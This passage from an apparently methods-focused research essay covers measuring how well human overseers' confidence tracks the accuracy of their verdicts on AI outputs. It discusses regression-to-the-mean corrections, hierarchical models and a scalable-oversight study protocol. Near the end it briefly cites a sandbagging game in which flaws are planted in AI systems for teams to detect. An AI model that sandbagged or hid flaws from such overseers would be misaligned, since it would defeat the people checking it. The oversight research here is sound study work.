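Many researchers would rather correct their data for regression to the mean than simulate it. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (Fontanari and Santos, 2025) shows how such corrections can go wrong. In its examples from biology, researchers test whether animals that start with a high value of some trait change less than others by plotting the later value minus the starting value against the starting value. The overconfidence graph has the same structure, because it plots confidence minus score against score.

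A popular correction, published by Berry and colleagues in 1984, adds 1 − r to the slope of that graph, where r is the correlation between the two measurements. A corrected slope of zero is supposed to mean that the change doesn't depend on the starting value. For overseers, it would mean that overconfidence doesn't depend on skill.

In the 20-output example, overseers who know their own accuracy have a slope of −0.614, and their confidence correlates with their scores at 0.621. The corrected slope is

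−0.614 + (1 − 0.621) = −0.235,

so they still appear to have a problem. Overseers who know nothing about their own accuracy and all say about 70% have a slope of −1 and a correlation of zero. Their corrected slope is −1 + 1 = 0, which looks perfect. The correction finds fault with the informed overseers and clears the ignorant ones.

Dividing by reliability, as psychologists usually do, is safer on average. It is algebraically the same as a method by Blomqvist that Fontanari and Santos found to be unbiased. But dividing by a number below 1 magnifies chance errors. In Fontanari and Santos's simulations with 100 individuals and a reliability of about 0.69, the corrected slope had about twice the variance of the uncorrected one, and with fewer than 50 individuals it sometimes took extreme values. The correction makes the margin of error about 2.6 times as wide for 20 outputs per overseer (reliability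 0.39) and about six times as wide for six tasks (reliability 0.16).

The conclusion can depend on the choice of method. Fontanari and Santos used data on 111 blue tits to test whether longer telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, shorten faster. The uncorrected slope was 0.77. Berry's correction gave −0.01, and Blomqvist's gave 0.52 (95% interval −0.32 to 1.08).

One recommended approach is to leave the data uncorrected and compare the observed slope with the slope that measurement error alone would produce, which is the reliability minus 1. In one simulated sample of 100 people's blood pressure, the observed slope was −0.42. Bootstrapping, which estimates how much the slope could vary by chance by redrawing people from the sample at random thousands of times and recalculating it, gave a 95% interval of −0.57 to −0.29. Measurement error alone would produce a slope of −0.31, which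 is inside that interval, so the sample gave no good evidence of a real effect.

Biologists often can't use this test because they have only two measurements per animal and don't know the reliability. Researchers who study overseers can estimate reliability from the agreement between odd-numbered and even-numbered scores, since every overseer gives many verdicts. The simulation gives a better benchmark than the simple formula, which ignores the ends of the confidence scale. With 14 points of reporting error on a scale from 50% to 100%, perfectly informed overseers would have a slope of about −0.67, not the −0.61 that the formula gives.

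### Estimating skill, bias and discrimination together

Most studies calculate a score and an insight measure for each person, then correlate the two as if both were exact. A hierarchical model instead estimates everyone's values together, along with how much those values vary across the group, and gives less weight to people when there is little evidence about them.

Suppose the group averages 70% with a true standard deviation of 8 points, and two overseers both score 60%. If one judged 20 outputs and the other judged 200, the model raises the first overseer's estimate to about 66%, but the second's only to about 61%, because a score based on fewer outputs is pulled further toward the group average.

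Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, applies this approach to the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. The data are counts of how often each overseer called sound and defective outputs sound or defective, at each level of confidence. The model looks for values that make these counts likely. For each overseer *j*, they are skill (d′), the cutoffs between levels of confidence, and the ratio *M*. Bias shows up in the cutoffs, since someone who gives high ratings on weak evidence has low ones. A researcher can test claim C by adding an equation such as

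log *M*ⱼ = μ + κ × (d′ⱼ − average d′) + individual variation.

Here μ describes the typical overseer's insight, and κ is positive if more skilled overseers make better use of the evidence behind their verdicts. The model gives a range of plausible values for κ that allows for the noise in each overseer's scores. Fleming points out that it also avoids adjusting the data when an overseer never uses one of the confidence levels, which is common when people give few verdicts.

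That model uses only the order of the ratings, so it can't test claim A. If overseers state probabilities, a second equation can relate these to how often the verdicts are right:

log odds of being right = a + b × log odds of the stated confidence + overseer + output.

The last two terms allow some overseers to be more accurate than others and some outputs to be harder to judge. For a typical overseer and output, calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. If a is negative, stated confidence is too high throughout. If b is below 1, confidence is too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, verdicts marked 90% are right 75% of the time and those marked 60% are right 55%.

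A hierarchical model can't make up for having too few verdicts per person. With six each, its estimate for any individual comes almost entirely from the group's data. The model also relies on the assumption that people vary around one average in a bell curve, so it can hide a small subgroup with no insight by pulling their estimates towards everyone else's.

### Which outputs to show

#### Hard questions

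Gigerenzer and colleagues gave their students 300 questions about cities and 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. They drew the cities at random from all those in West Germany with more than 100,000 people, and used every pair. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were 66.7% confident but only 52.9% right, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. When they said they were certain, they were right 72% of the time, compared with 91% for the city questions.

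The two sets of questions also differed in topic, so the researchers picked out 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones. The students looked as overconfident on these as on the general-knowledge questions. Choosing hard cases was enough to make well-calibrated people look badly calibrated. Researchers do the same thing when they select outputs because earlier reviewers or the AI got them wrong.

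Juslin and colleagues suggest a stricter standard for two-choice questions. Many artefacts produce overconfidence when people get less than about 75% right, so the convincing cases are those where people are overconfident despite scoring higher. They found no general-knowledge study with randomly drawn questions, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence. But Harvey's review of the debate three years earlier concluded that some overconfidence remained with representative questions. Neither review covers people checking AI outputs.

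Koriat (2018) argues that random sampling may be the reason researchers conclude that people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer feels confident whenever code looks conventional. If conventional code usually works, the reviewer's confidence will be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones in a random sample. Among conventional-looking code with a subtle bug, confidence won't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones, and may even be higher for the wrong ones. A study can include both randomly sampled code and code with such bugs, as long as it reports the results separately.

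#### A fixed error rate

Recchia and colleagues explain that making the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, as in consultancy, yields as much data on wrong answers as on right ones and prevents judges from scoring well by always agreeing. But this design can't show what happens when judges know that the AI is usually right.

The error rate also changes how confident a good judge should be. Suppose an overseer runs a check that sound outputs pass 90% of the time and defective ones pass 50% of the time. If a share *e* of all outputs is defective, the share of passing outputs that are sound is

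0.9 × (1 − e) / (0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × e).

This is 98.9% when 2% of outputs are wrong, 84% when 25% are wrong, and only 64% when 50% are wrong. An overseer who is justifiably 99% confident at work, and stays that confident in a laboratory where half the outputs are wrong, will look 35 points overconfident.

Telling overseers the error rate removes most of this problem. Researchers can then use the same formula to apply laboratory results to the workplace. They replace 0.9 and 0.5 with the shares of sound and defective outputs, respectively, that overseers accepted with at least 90% confidence, and use the workplace's real error rate. This assumes that people check equally carefully at the laboratory and workplace error rates, but someone who finds an error in every other output may well search harder than someone who finds one a week.

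### How many errors are enough?

When errors are rare, even a large study can contain little evidence about them. At a 2% error rate, 2,500 judgements include about 50 errors. If 25 overseers make 100 judgements each, each overseer sees about two errors.

Suppose the overseers catch half the errors and never reject a sound output. Their verdicts are then right 99% of the time, and the study measures that accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points, so it can compare average confidence with accuracy precisely. But the 50% catch rate has a margin of error of 14 points either way. Only 25 verdicts are wrong, so an area under the type-2 ROC curve of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 0.11 and could easily be due to chance. The study can therefore test claim A on average, but it is far too small to test claim B.

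If the researchers raise the error rate to 20%, the same 2,500 judgements include 500 errors, and the margin on the area shrinks to about 0.04. They can raise it by planting errors or by adding real ones that experts found in a much larger pool. Real errors are better if there are enough of them, because the researchers don't have to guess what the AI's mistakes look like.

The number of different errors matters as much as the number of judgements. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the true catch rates for silent defects had a standard deviation of about 19 points across the six tasks, after allowing for chance. Even with unlimited programmers, six tasks would therefore leave a margin of error of at least 15 points on the catch rate for silent defects in general. Showing 200 different errors to three people each would be better than showing ten errors to 60 people each.

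### A protocol for a scalable-oversight study

Suppose a lab wants to know how far to trust people who judge an AI's answers after watching a debate, and the AI is wrong 10% of the time. The lab can test claims A and B with 90 judges who each see 40 answers. At ten minutes per answer, each judge would work for nearly seven hours.

1. **Decide what would count.** Write down in advance, for example, that claim A holds if verdicts marked 90% or higher are right less than 85% of the time at the real error rate, with the margin of error included.

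2. **Draw the answers.** Take 600 at random from the AI's real work and have experts check them. Add 200 more that experts already know to be wrong. Give 60 of the judges 30 answers from the random set and ten from the known errors, so that three judges see each answer. About a third of what they see will be wrong, and they produce around 780 judgements of errors.

3. **Check whether the extra errors change behaviour.** Randomly assign the other 30 judges to see only answers from the random set. They will meet about 120 errors between them, enough to detect a difference of around ten points in the catch rate. If they miss far more errors than the others do, translating the results to the real error rate won't work.

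4. **Tell each group its error rate, and ask a clear question.** After each verdict, ask "What is the chance that your verdict is right?" on a scale from 0% to 100%. Vaguer labels cause trouble later. The researchers in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* had planned to subtract accuracy from confidence, but dropped the idea because "0% confident" could have meant a 50% chance of being right. Judges won't misuse the lower half of the scale much. When Gigerenzer and colleagues offered it to 47 students, they went below 50% on only 1.1% of their answers.

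5. **Be specific about any bonus.** In the same researchers' first experiment, a prize for the "best performance", which they didn't define, raised overconfidence by 3.6 points on average. A flat fee is better than a vague prize.

6. **Randomise the order and hold back the results.** Dissanayake and colleagues found that people caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed, but a fixed order could easily distort a comparison. They also showed people their results halfway through, so nobody can say how much of the later improvement came from feedback and how much from practice.

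7. **Repeat a few answers.** Show each judge four of their answers again on another day, and use the differences to estimate reporting noise. Leave the second ratings out of the main analysis.

8. **Analyse simulated data first.** Before recruiting, run the whole analysis on simulated judges with perfect insight and on others with none. If the results overlap, change the statistic or the size of the study. Afterwards, compare the real results with both populations.

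For claim A, the main result is a table of how often verdicts were right at each level of stated confidence, adjusted to the real error rate. For claim B, the main result is the area under the type-2 ROC curve, calculated separately for each judge so that judges who tend to give high or low confidence ratings don't distort it. The analysis should report results for the random answers and the known errors both separately and combined.

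This plan can't test claim C. Testing it would require a separate set of answers to measure skill, at least 100 more answers with confidence ratings, and far more judges. If each answer takes ten minutes, few labs would have the resources. A lab that mainly wants to decide which verdicts to recheck doesn't need to test claim C, because it can measure how useful each group's confidence is without knowing why.

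To test whether the debate affects confidence, the lab can randomly assign half of each group to see the answer without the debate. It can then compare the two halves on average confidence and on discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Adapting the protocol to red-teaming

For single attempts, the main change is to ask the red-teamer what share of a five-person panel will call the response a failure. The panel should judge a random sample of all attempts, including those the red-teamer dismissed. If it judges only the reported successes, it can find false alarms but not failures the red-teamer missed.

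To test overseers' judgments of whole systems, researchers can plant flaws in some systems and leave others clean, as Taylor and colleagues did in their sandbagging game, but they should leave out that game's thresholds, which reward exaggeration. They should tell the teams what share of the systems is flawed and score the teams' stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule. Because one team's mistakes are not independent, 12 teams judging five systems each provide much more evidence than one team judging 60.

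Planted flaws don't show whether a team is right to think that a real system has no serious failures left. A developer can get closer by asking the team to estimate the chance that a second team will find a serious failure within, say, 40 hours, before that team starts work. If the first team is calibrated and predicts 20% for each of 30 searches, about six should find a serious failure. If 12 do, the team was almost certainly overconfident, because a calibrated team would see 12 or more only about 1% of the time (treating the predictions as independent). The second team should have different skills and choose its own targets, since the first team can look well calibrated when it isn't if both overlook the same kind of failure.
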